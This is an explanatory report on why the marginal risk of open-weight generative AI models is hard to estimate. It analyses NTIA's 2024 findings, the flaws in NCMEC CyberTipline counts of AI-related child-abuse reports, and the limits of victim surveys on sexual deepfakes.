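# Why the marginal risk of open generative AI models is hard to measure

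## What marginal risk is and why it has been asked of open models

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them remotely, while others publish them for anyone to download and run. The marginal risk of publishing a model is the harm that follows beyond what would have happened anyway with older software or models people already had. Regulators care about marginal risk because it helps them decide whether downloadable models need their own rules, but it is very hard to estimate.

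In 2024, the US government ran into the difficulty of measuring marginal risk. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. In section 4.6, he instructed the Department of Commerce to consult the public on powerful downloadable models and then report to him on their benefits and risks. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did this work. In February it published a consultation document, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA asked how the security risks of such models compare with those of closed models, and how they compare with those of other software and information resources. It received 332 comments, held two public events, and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024)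 on July 30.

One chapter, NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, deals with harm to individuals and to public life. There the agency wrote that precise estimates of these risks, especially of what open models add over other models, are "challenging to produce". It gave two reasons: societal harms are hard to report accurately, and the models are new, above all the ones that generate images and video. In the chapter that introduces the findings, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency was blunter. Even a perfect forecast of how future models will perform would leave their marginal risk "extremely difficult" to quantify. (Its policy advice, which NTIA (2024) summed up in a fact sheet, was to monitor open models and not to restrict the current ones.)

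Poor reporting and novelty would make any count of AI harm unreliable, even for closed models, so they don't explain why NTIA wrote "especially". The extra difficulty comes partly from what a developer gives up by publishing a model and partly from what "marginal" means.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output for any input. People can use a closed model only through its developer's website, app or programming interface, so the developer can add safeguards, meaning filters, refusals and account checks that limit what the model will do for users. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Older sources, including NTIA's, use the term "open foundation model", where a foundation model is one that people can adapt to many purposes. "Open source" is usually the wrong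 term, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, because most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to recall released weights, and weak monitoring. These properties are meant to explain benefits as well as risks. Each also affects attempts to measure harm.

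Access is broad because a developer can hardly enforce conditions on who gets the weights. Meta's first LLaMA model, for example, leaked online in March 2023. Some barriers remain, such as the skill and computing power needed to run a large model. But no one knows how many people are running a downloaded model, whereas the developer of a closed model knows how many accounts it has.

Customisation mostly means fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it produces. Fine-tuning takes far less money and expertise than training a model from scratch, so a small team can use it to make a model that works in a minority language. A user can also train the safeguards away and pass the altered model on. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues cite work showing that it can weaken safeguards there too.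 Fine-tuning makes risk harder to measure because the model that did the harm may be many modifications removed from the one the developer released.

Users can run an open model's weights on their own hardware, so hospitals and banks can work with confidential data without sending it to anyone. Several prominent image generators run on a laptop or a phone. When a model runs locally, no requests pass through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot monitor how it is used. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers know which models they are running and could help monitor use, but they cannot see what happens on a home computer.

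A developer also cannot recall the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, but not the copies that people have already made. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities. So nobody can withdraw a model for a year to see whether the harm falls.

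Weak monitoring is probably the biggest obstacle to estimating marginal risk. The developer of a closed model can log requests, refusals and banned accounts, but no such log exists for an open-weight model running locally. Even a crude comparison of how often people misuse each kind therefore has data only for closed models.

### The definition

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase societal risk from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. NTIA adopted the idea. Its own wording, in NTIA's *Background*, covers benefits as well as risks and does not stop at intentional misuse. As a formula:

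MR = E[harm | release] − E[harm | baseline]

E stands for expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The vertical bar means "given". "Release" is the case in which the developer publishes the model's weights, and "baseline" is a stated comparison case in which it doesn't. The baseline might be a world with only older tools, a world where the same model stays behind a programming interface, or today's world, with all the open-weight models already in circulation.

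Suppose people make 1,000 abusive images in a year when an image model is available, and would have made 900 with other tools if it were not. The model's marginal harm is the additional 100 images. The other 900 are substitution, meaning harm that would have happened anyway by other means.

Marginal risk is a difference, not a ratio. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why with causes of death: a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. Marginal risk can also be negative. Kapoor and colleagues note that defenders use open models too, for instance to build better disinformation detectors or to find software flaws before attackers do, and a release that helped defenders more than attackers would reduce expected harm. Harms measured in images, victims, dollars and lost votes can't be added together, so in practice each kind of harm gets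 its own estimate.

Older safety fields mostly work with absolute risk, the total amount. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how safe other aircraft are. NTIA instead asked about the marginal risk of open models because it wanted to avoid restricting them more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. If a closed model and a search engine would have given an attacker the same help, a rule aimed only at open weights would burden their users and protect hardly anyone.

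The commenters mostly agreed. They included companies with a stake in the answer, such as Meta, Microsoft and GitHub, and civil-society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. GitHub told NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. That may well have been true, but under such a standard an unmeasured marginal risk counts the same as a small one. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

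The agency also counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from non-AI technology and from AI models outside the executive order's definition. It also had to come from models not yet released and add to the risk from those already available. NTIA conceded that such risks are difficult to assess on current evidence.

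### Why nobody can observe the baseline

Once a developer has published a model, the harm that occurs can be recorded, although the records may be incomplete or inaccurate. No survey or police database can record the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred over the same period if the model had not been released.

Comparing harm with the year before a model's release can mislead, because over the same period other developers release models, computers get cheaper, reporting rules change and more people learn what the tools can do. A rise in harm may therefore owe little to the model in question. Medical researchers deal with this problem by using a control group, which receives everything except the treatment. No country can serve as a control group for an open model, because the weights cross borders as soon as they are online.

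Before a release, by contrast, people can study the status quo but have to guess how much harm there would be with the model in circulation. NTIA recognized that most research covers models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

In practice, researchers estimate the missing baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as the risk without any language models and estimates it from historical frequencies, past incidents and the judgement of experts in the relevant field. The paper then estimates the risk with the models included, and the difference between the two estimates is the marginal risk. This approach is reasonable, but no one can check the baseline against a world without language models, so the size of the error remains unknown.

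Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, write that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but an evaluator can still compare one situation with another. Their view differs from NTIA's because the two have different harms in mind. For an engineered pandemic, there are no events to count, so the workable comparison is between what two models can do in a test, though a difference in capability does not necessarily mean a difference in harm. For abusive imagery, there are many cases and evaluators can begin to count them, but it is hard to know how many would have occurred anyway.

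The gap has not closed since 2024. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the risk of open-weight models relative to closed ones as unclear. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), dated November, most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. This is partly due to neglect. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation standards they propose for such models, and most met none. Better testing would help, but it would not reveal the baseline against which marginal risk is measured.

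### From a harmful act to an estimate

The clearest cases of harm from open image models involve child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CSAM is imagery that sexually abuses or exploits children, and in this report the term includes AI-generated imagery. NCII is sexual imagery of a person made or shared without their consent.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much NCII one open-weight model has added in a year, and has only the cases that came to light. Someone makes an image with the model. The victim, a platform or a bystander reports it, or nobody does. Whoever receives the report has to recognise that the image is AI-made. Then comes attribution, which is finding out which model produced it. Last, the researcher has to judge how many of the images their makers would have produced anyway with something else. Written out:

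marginal acts = traced cases ÷ (share reported × share recognised × share attributed) × (1 − share substituted)

Say there are 100 traced cases. If victims and others report one act in five, reviewers recognise half of the reported images as AI-made, and attribution succeeds for half of those, then the 100 cases stand for 2,000 acts. If 40% of these would have happened anyway, the model added 1,200. Now let the true reporting share be one in ten. The answer doubles to 2,400, and the researcher's 100 cases look exactly as they did before. (All these figures are invented.)

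The shares also depend on each other. A very realistic image is more likely to pass as a photograph, and a victim who never learns an image exists cannot report it. So the cases that reach the end of the chain may differ in kind from those that drop out, and dividing by an average share will not correct for that.

Better record-keeping can improve most of these numbers. A well-run tip line provides better data on reporting, and a good detector provides better data on recognition. The exception is the substitution share, which depends on what people would have done otherwise, so estimating it runs into the same problem of a baseline that can't be observed.

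The formula also counts a substituted act as adding no harm, which is too simple. An offender who would once have made a crude composite may now make a convincing picture, which leaves the victim worse off even though the number of acts is the same. Some harm also comes from the total volume of images rather than from any single one. NTIA worried that the quantity of AI-generated material could overwhelm platforms' safety teams and law enforcement's capacity to process reports of CSAM. Reports about real children in danger would then presumably be handled more slowly too.

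### Knowing the direction without the size

Researchers can show that a release has added harm by showing that the substitution share is below 100% and that no benefit elsewhere cancels the remainder. To estimate how much harm it added, they need the share itself. This is why NTIA could reach a firm finding on CSAM and NCII in the same chapter where it called precise estimates hard to produce.

NTIA concluded that open models increase the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), compared with both closed models and older technology, because they allow faster production in greater volume. It argued that before generative AI, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic and anime-style, and convincing NCII took photo-editing skill and considerable time. Open models sharply reduced the skill and time needed. Closed developers can block such requests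 more easily, whereas users of open-weight models can remove the block. Researchers documented significant increases in AI-made CSAM and NCII after open image models appeared. Kapoor and colleagues, using a six-step framework, had already judged the marginal risk for NCII to be considerable.

This seems right about the direction of the effect. It would be wrong only if practically everyone who used an open model for this purpose would otherwise have found another way, which is implausible given how much less skill and effort is now needed. But the argument provides very little evidence about the size of the effect. NTIA wrote that open models generate most of this material, but gave no figure and no source. The most publicised case it mentions, the sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, came from a closed model. NCII also predates open image generators. Kapoor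 and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation of a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Neither case overturns the finding, but both mean that some of the harm now associated with open models would have happened without them, and nobody can say how much.

The finding also doesn't fit NTIA's own test well. The agency had said that marginal risk should mean the risk future models add to that of models already released, but the imagery it describes came from models already released, which also fell below the size threshold in the executive order. The finding is better read as a judgement about what past releases added. The next image model could add little risk because the earlier ones are still in circulation.

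NTIA was much less sure about political content, and its statements on deepfakes came close to contradicting each other. It wrote that open models' ability to produce convincing political deepfakes had introduced marginal risk to democratic processes, but a few paragraphs later it wrote that current open models may not substantially worsen the problem, since closed models can make deepfakes too. For example, a proprietary voice-cloning model produced the fake robocall in President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in the January 2024 New Hampshire primary.

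NTIA called assessments "mixed" as to whether open models pose disinformation risks distinct from those of closed ones. The answer depends on what limits a disinformation campaign. If the limit is making false content, cheaper production means more harm, and open models make it available to more actors. Some researchers argue that the limit is instead distribution, in which case more text changes little unless its volume alone can overwhelm the platforms that are meant to stop it. NTIA also cites a policy guide from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, whose researchers argue that generative tools may help the people who counter disinformation. The tools could then reduce harm overall. India's 2024 election shows how much outcomes can differ from expectations. Campaigners there used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name, and observers feared that people would not be able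 to tell real from fake. At least some accounts after the vote reported that this had not happened, and that politicians had found it easier to talk to voters in the country's 22 official languages.

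## What a report to a child-protection tip line counts

Any estimate of the harm from open image models starts with known cases. For AI and child abuse in the United States, the most quoted number is the count of reports to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established, runs the tip line and passes reports to law enforcement. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but most of the 2025 reports were not about AI-made images.

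### Who files the reports, and what one checkbox means

Online companies filed all but about 170,000 of the 21.3 million CyberTipline reports of all kinds in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public filed the rest. Federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM on their services once they become aware of it, and in 2024 the REPORT Act extended this duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. The law does not require companies to search for the material. They can choose to check files against NCMEC's list of known CSAM, but only 78 companies were receiving the list at the end of 2025. More than 2,000 companies have registered to file reports, but just over 300 filed any in 2025. Five of them filed more than three quarters of the total, so a change of practice at one large company can move the national figure.

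NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023 but didn't give companies an option to flag files as AI-generated until that October, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Some of the 14-fold rise in these reports from 2023 to 2024 may come from the new option.

NCMEC's report form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which its technical documentation defines as meaning that a file contains content believed to be AI-generated. In practice companies use it for much else, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* after interviewing NCMEC and several of the companies about the form. A company might tick the box because its model produced an abusive image, because a user typed a request for one, because a user uploaded an existing abuse photograph to a chatbot, or because old photographs turned up in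 data collected to train a model. The form has a free-text field where companies can explain which they mean, but a company that files automatically may well leave it blank.

The count of AI-made images can also be too low. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed 52 people, including platform staff, for Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (May 2025). They found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically trying to work out whether AI made it. A social network can therefore report an AI-made image and leave the box empty, and NCMEC's staff label far more files as AI-made than the companies do. Frontline platform staff told the researchers they believed AI-made CSAM was still rare on their services, but this is weak evidence because the companies don't check systematically.

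NCMEC's yearly totals cover every report with a "nexus" to generative AI. *The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 2026) applies the term to images and videos that NCMEC staff labelled as AI-made, plus other files, chats and activity in which AI was connected to the exploitation "in some way". In June 2026, US Senator Ossoff of Georgia was still asking NCMEC to define "nexus" and split the counts by type (Ossoff, 2026).

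### How old photographs became a flood of AI images

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline described AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as "flooding the Internet". The next day the newspaper added a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, saying that the figure included attempts to create material as well as finished material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports. NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase" in a blog post that gave no breakdown, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

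Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. The public learned what they were in late January 2026 from a Bloomberg investigation, which also ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon had been scanning data it had gathered to train AI models for copies of known abuse images. According to the company, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, which means at least 78% of the total did not.

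Many had nothing to do with child abuse either. This kind of scan computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each picture and compares it with the hashes of images already confirmed as CSAM. Some types of hash change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so the operator can accept near matches and has to decide how close they must be. Amazon set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. It told Bloomberg that this produced "a high percentage of false positives", meaning harmless items flagged by mistake.

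Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that it had detected 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM in training data during 2025. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.6 percent. Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce this result. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon says it scanned billions of items. A scanner that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand generates a million false reports for every billion items. If real abuse images are far rarer than one in a thousand, almost every flag is wrong.

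The reports were also useless to the police. Amazon supplied neither the file nor its hash, and NCMEC found that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, because they gave no location or suspect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Amazon says it warned NCMEC about the missing detail in 2024, when it set up a separate account for these reports, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC says it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. Both may be right, since Amazon's warning was not about wrong matches. The separate account allowed NCMEC to subtract Amazon's reports afterwards.

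### Whether a better form would help

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the day the Bloomberg article came out. She thought Amazon had behaved badly but pointed out that NCMEC designs the form. Because the form has only one checkbox, a report of old photographs in training data looks the same as a report of a new AI-made image unless the company adds an explanation. She asked NCMEC to let companies specify what role AI had played.

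NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul of its reporting systems, which would allow more detailed reports. But it said that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to enter, so the quality of a report depends on the information they provide, however good the form is. It added that Amazon had chosen to provide almost no information.

The two sides were describing different failures. Amazon knew it was scanning training data, so a checkbox for that, or one sentence in the free-text field, would probably have prevented six months of confusion. But a checkbox won't help a moderator who can't tell whether a picture is AI-made, or whose employer doesn't ask.

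Since then the companies have changed what they send. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight of them. The committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* reports that by August Amazon was having people confirm matches from the public web before it filed reports, and was including the files and their web addresses. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had started to include the prompts behind generated images where they applied. The committee lists only changes by companies, and there is no public sign that NCMEC has split the "Generative AI" checkbox. In November 2026 Childlight, a child-safety institute, was still recommending clearer categories, such as separate ones for fully synthetic images and altered pictures of real children.

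### What was left of the 1.5 million

NCMEC published a breakdown of the 2025 figure at the end of March 2026:

| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data (without Amazon) | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | over 30,000 |
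| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file by means of AI, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as chat-based exploitation | over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to know how | over 133,000 |

Only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM clearly concern finished AI-made material. They are less than half of one percent of the 1.5 million.

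The group of 145,000 is the hardest to interpret. Altering an abuse image with AI creates a new abuse image, but "engaging with" one might mean only uploading it to a chatbot. In that case a crime has taken place, but AI has made nothing. NCMEC adds this group to the 7,000 and the 30,000 in its annual report, and describes the total of 182,000 as reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. That description fits only if nearly all of the 145,000 involved at least an attempt to make something.

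The breakdown also didn't add up. Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the total of 1.5 million leaves about 400,000, but the other categories come to only about 330,000. NCMEC has since revised its web page on the subject, *Generative AI (GAI)*, which now gives a 2025 total of "more than 400,000" and leaves out Amazon's reports. The five categories with a known use of AI are unchanged, but the unclassifiable group has grown from 133,000 to more than 200,000, which roughly accounts for the difference. NCMEC gives no reason for the change. On the new figures, it doesn't know how AI was involved in about half of the reports.

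Pfefferkorn's most optimistic claim, made in January, was that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" and had never increased massively. Part of her evidence was a remark to Bloomberg by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". If McNulty meant all AI-related reports, NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, contradicts her, because the number without Amazon was about six times the total for 2024. Even the half-year figures from July 2025 showed 105,000 reports without Amazon's, 75,000 of them from OpenAI. Perhaps McNulty meant only training data, the subject of the article, but 12,000 reports is not a tiny number either.

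The breakdown can't settle Pfefferkorn's own claim, which was about material made by AI. The count ranges from 7,000 reports, if only the clear cases are included, to more than 380,000, if every attempt, every altered or uploaded file and every unclassifiable report is added. She was right that most of the surge in early 2025 was not AI-made imagery. But such imagery could still have increased greatly, because reports from everyone else had multiplied too.

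AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon may have risen by more than NCMEC's figures indicate. Pfefferkorn mentions that Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If Amazon ticked the AI box on those too, they make up nearly half of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports, a total NCMEC has not revised. Removing Amazon's reports from both years would then turn a sixfold rise into an elevenfold one.

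In November 2026 Childlight calculated from the revised series that AI-related reports had risen by more than 8,400% since 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) explained that these were tips, not victims or images, and repeated Childlight's warning that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. The full headline of IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) also referred to children "targeted through fake images". The calculation is correct, but it starts from a year in which the checkbox existed for about three months, and half of the reports in its final year are unclassifiable.

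At a press conference that the Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff described in *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*, John Shehan of NCMEC said that 14 reports of AI-generated CSAM were made available to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation in 2023, 105 in 2024 and 202 in 2025. The Georgia count nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the national AI series grew 22-fold as first published and sixfold as revised. One state's small numbers can't establish a national trend, but they suggest that AI-made material grew much more slowly in 2025 than the national totals did.

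Georgia then received 448 reports in the first quarter of 2026, more than in the previous three years together. Some of this may be a real increase. But NCMEC can refer a report to a state's police only if it knows where the offence took place, and companies had just begun to supply better location data. Fernández (2026), writing to Grassley for xAI, said that all of the company's 2026 reports contained fuller user information, and that by January 10 it had resubmitted older reports with the missing details. Reports that previously had no known location could now reach Georgia, so the state's count could rise even if abuse there had not increased.

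### Reports, images, victims and offenders

A CyberTipline report is a company's notice of a suspected incident, and it may contain many files or none. Across all subjects, the companies' reports in 2025 contained 61.8 million files, about three per report. Many of these were copies, as only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The number of files is therefore a poor measure of how many different images there are, and an even poorer measure of how many children they show.

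Reports don't correspond one-to-one with offenders either. xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, but its resubmission covered 28,255 users. If the resubmission included all its past reports, as the Senate committee's account implies, xAI filed an average of nearly five reports per user.

NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-made CSAM in 2024 and 2025. The true number is almost certainly higher, since many victims are never identified, but nobody can work it out from the number of reports.

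How a company packages its reports matters too. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, Discord planned to combine its reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates. Its count should then go down without any change in what its users do. Put roughly:

reports = (acts × share detected × reports per detected act) + false reports

Only the number of acts measures how often the abuse happens. More scanning raises the share detected, and looser scanning also adds false reports. Suppose 10,000 people upload abusive images in each of two years, and companies detect 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second. With one report for each detected upload, the count goes from 1,000 to 3,000 while the abuse stays constant. (These figures are invented.)

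For example, online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes this twelvefold rise to the REPORT Act, which made such reports compulsory, and says the numbers are becoming more realistic. Meta, which filed nearly 11 million reports of all kinds in 2025, similarly told Grassley that its high numbers reflect its investment in detection and not a worse problem on its apps. Meta has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the logic is sound, because a company that stopped looking would file fewer reports and appear safer.

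The same caution applies to reports from AI companies. By April 22, 2026, xAI had filed more than 127,000 reports for the year, almost as many as in all of 2025. The increase could be due to more abuse, more users or better detection, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

The share detected is probably much lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody monitors a model that runs on a home computer. A company can report an image made that way only after someone uploads it to an online service. Even then, hash matching will usually miss a new image, because its hash isn't yet on the list of known images. If a moderator or another user notices the image, the platform may still report it without ticking the AI box. The CyberTipline's AI figures therefore overrepresent closed models. If offenders moved from a closed service to an open-weight model,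 the count could fall while the abuse continued or increased.

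## Victim surveys, incident databases and loss figures

Tip lines miss images that companies don't find. Surveys capture some of this harm by asking people whether anyone has made a sexual fake of them. Incident databases collect cases from the news, and crime statistics total the losses victims report. The resulting figures range from a few hundred incidents a year to more than a million victims, and none separates harm involving open models from harm involving closed ones.

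### What the surveys asked

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) provided the early benchmark, surveying 16,693 adults in ten countries through the pollster YouGov in May and June 2023. Of these, 2.2% reported being victims of deepfake pornography, with a 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who was sampled, of 1.8% to 2.6%. About 1.2% said someone had made such material of them, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to.

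Respondents first answered general questions about intimate images that others had taken, made or shared without their consent since they turned 18. Those who mentioned digitally altered images were then asked whether these included a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. The 2.2% therefore excludes people whose only fakes were still photographs. Because photographs are easier to fake than videos, the figure probably left out a good part of the problem even in 2023.

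Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, found a higher rate among young people. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), it surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online in September and October 2024. It asked whether, "to the best of your knowledge", anyone had ever "used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". Six percent (82 people) said yes.

The most widely reported figure comes from UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), a February statement that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The number is an estimate from a joint study with the police organisation INTERPOL and ECPAT International, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, then scaled up the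 national rates with population data and estimates of how many children are online.

UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a later report from the agency's research office, gives the question's wording and the results for nine countries. The survey asked children how often certain things had happened to them in the past year, including "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Any answer other than "never", even "rarely", counted as a yes. The rates averaged 2%, and scaling them up gave an estimate of 1,114,012 children.

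| | Umbach and colleagues | Thorn | UNICEF Innocenti |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who answered | 16,693 adults in 10 countries | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 9 countries |
| When | May to June 2023 | September to October 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
| What counted | Deepfake videos, including threats to share them | Deepfake nudes made with "technology" | Sexual images or videos made with AI |
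| Period covered | Since age 18 | Ever | Past year |
| Share saying yes | 2.2% | 6% | 0.4% to 4.3%, depending on the country |

### Why the rates differ, and which way they err

Differences in the survey questions may explain much of the gap between 2% and 6%. Thorn asked about a whole lifetime and UNICEF asked about one year, so the two rates could describe the same level of abuse. The adult survey covered a longer period than UNICEF's but a narrower kind of material. It also took place more than a year before the other two, when fewer people had access to good image generators.

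All three surveys miss victims who don't know they are victims. This is a worse problem for synthetic images than for real ones, because the victim of a fake need not have posed for it or even met the person who made it. A picture that its maker never shows to anyone will not appear in any survey of victims. The surveys mostly pick up fakes that someone sent to the victim, passed around at school or used as a threat. These are probably the most harmful cases, but they may be a small part of what people produce with image models.

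Other victims know about the images but don't report them in surveys. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey of several countries, says its rates may be too low because some victims intentionally under-report and others don't know they are victims. Children have particular reason to keep quiet. Thorn recruited its 13- to 17-year-olds through their caregivers, who had to consent. Only a third of the victims in its full sample had told a parent or another trusted relative, and a teenager who has kept the images secret at home may well not mention them in a questionnaire that came through a parent. Thorn tried to counter this by repeating, before each sensitive question, that answers were anonymous and that victims were never to blame.

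Willingness to talk also varies between countries. UNICEF's rate for North Macedonia is 4.3%, compared with 0.6% in neighbouring Serbia and 0.4% in Montenegro. With about 1,000 children surveyed per country, the gap is too large to be chance. It may reflect a real difference in how common this abuse is, but UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking countries on its survey results, since a higher rate may partly mean that children there recognise abuse more readily and feel safer disclosing it.

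Awareness can't be the whole explanation, though. In the adult survey, South Korea had the lowest share of people who were "quite familiar" with deepfake pornography (3.0%) but the second-highest share of victims (3.1%).

UNICEF's question also requires children to know how someone made the picture. The report illustrates AI abuse with a young woman from Montenegro who received a photograph with her head on another person's body, but her account doesn't indicate whether the maker used AI or ordinary photo-editing software. Thorn's word "technology" avoids this problem, but a yes could then refer to either AI or ordinary software.

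So far most of these errors make the rates too low, and it is tempting to treat survey figures as a minimum, as UNICEF did when it wrote "at least 1.2 million". But rare experiences are easy to overcount. Suppose 10 children in a sample of 1,000 are victims and half of them admit it. If just 1% of the other 990 tick the wrong box, misunderstand the question or answer as a joke, they add about 10 false cases to the 5 true ones. The survey then reports a rate of 1.5% when the truth is 1%, and two thirds of its victims aren't victims. (These figures are invented.)

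Nobody knows how many false answers these surveys contain, but there are small signs of some. In Thorn's sample, 3% of the teenage girls reported having used Grindr, a dating app mainly for gay and bisexual men. Some may have done so, but errors of that size would greatly affect a victimisation rate of 6%. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, slightly more people said that someone had posted a deepfake of them than that someone had made one, although a deepfake has to be made before it can be posted. The difference is within sampling error, but at least some respondents must have interpreted the two questions differently than the researchers intended.

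Scaling the survey results up to whole populations then magnifies every error. If each of UNICEF's nine samples had 1,000 children, the estimate of 1.1 million victims rests on about 180 children who said yes. Pakistan and Brazil account for 70% of the total because they have so many children online. Pakistan's rate of 1.2% would be about 12 children, each representing more than 23,000 others. Even if the sample were perfectly random, 12 out of 1,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.1%, or between 160,000 and 490,000 children in Pakistan.

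Despite these limitations, the surveys indicate how common the experience is, which tip lines can't. Three research teams using different methods found rates of roughly one to several percent, so the experience is neither extremely rare nor typical. That range is still very imprecise for estimating marginal risk.

### How many victims report

Surveys can also help researchers estimate how many harmful acts lie behind the recorded cases, by showing what share of acts is reported. Among the 82 victims in Thorn's survey, 35% had reported the person responsible to an app or platform and 21% had gone to the police. If those rates held generally, a researcher with only police reports could multiply their number by about five to estimate how many victims know what happened to them. With so few respondents, however, the true police share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 30%, so the multiplier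 could be anywhere from about three to eight.

The UNICEF Innocenti study suggests a far larger correction. Children had reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline, so a multiplier based on that rate would exceed 100. In more than four cases out of ten, they had told no one. The two results don't contradict each other, because UNICEF's covers many kinds of online sexual abuse, above all unwanted sexual messages, which children may not think worth reporting. It also covers 21 countries, some with few services to report to. But a researcher who needs a reporting rate for faked images in Brazil, for example, has no good reason to choose one figure over the other.

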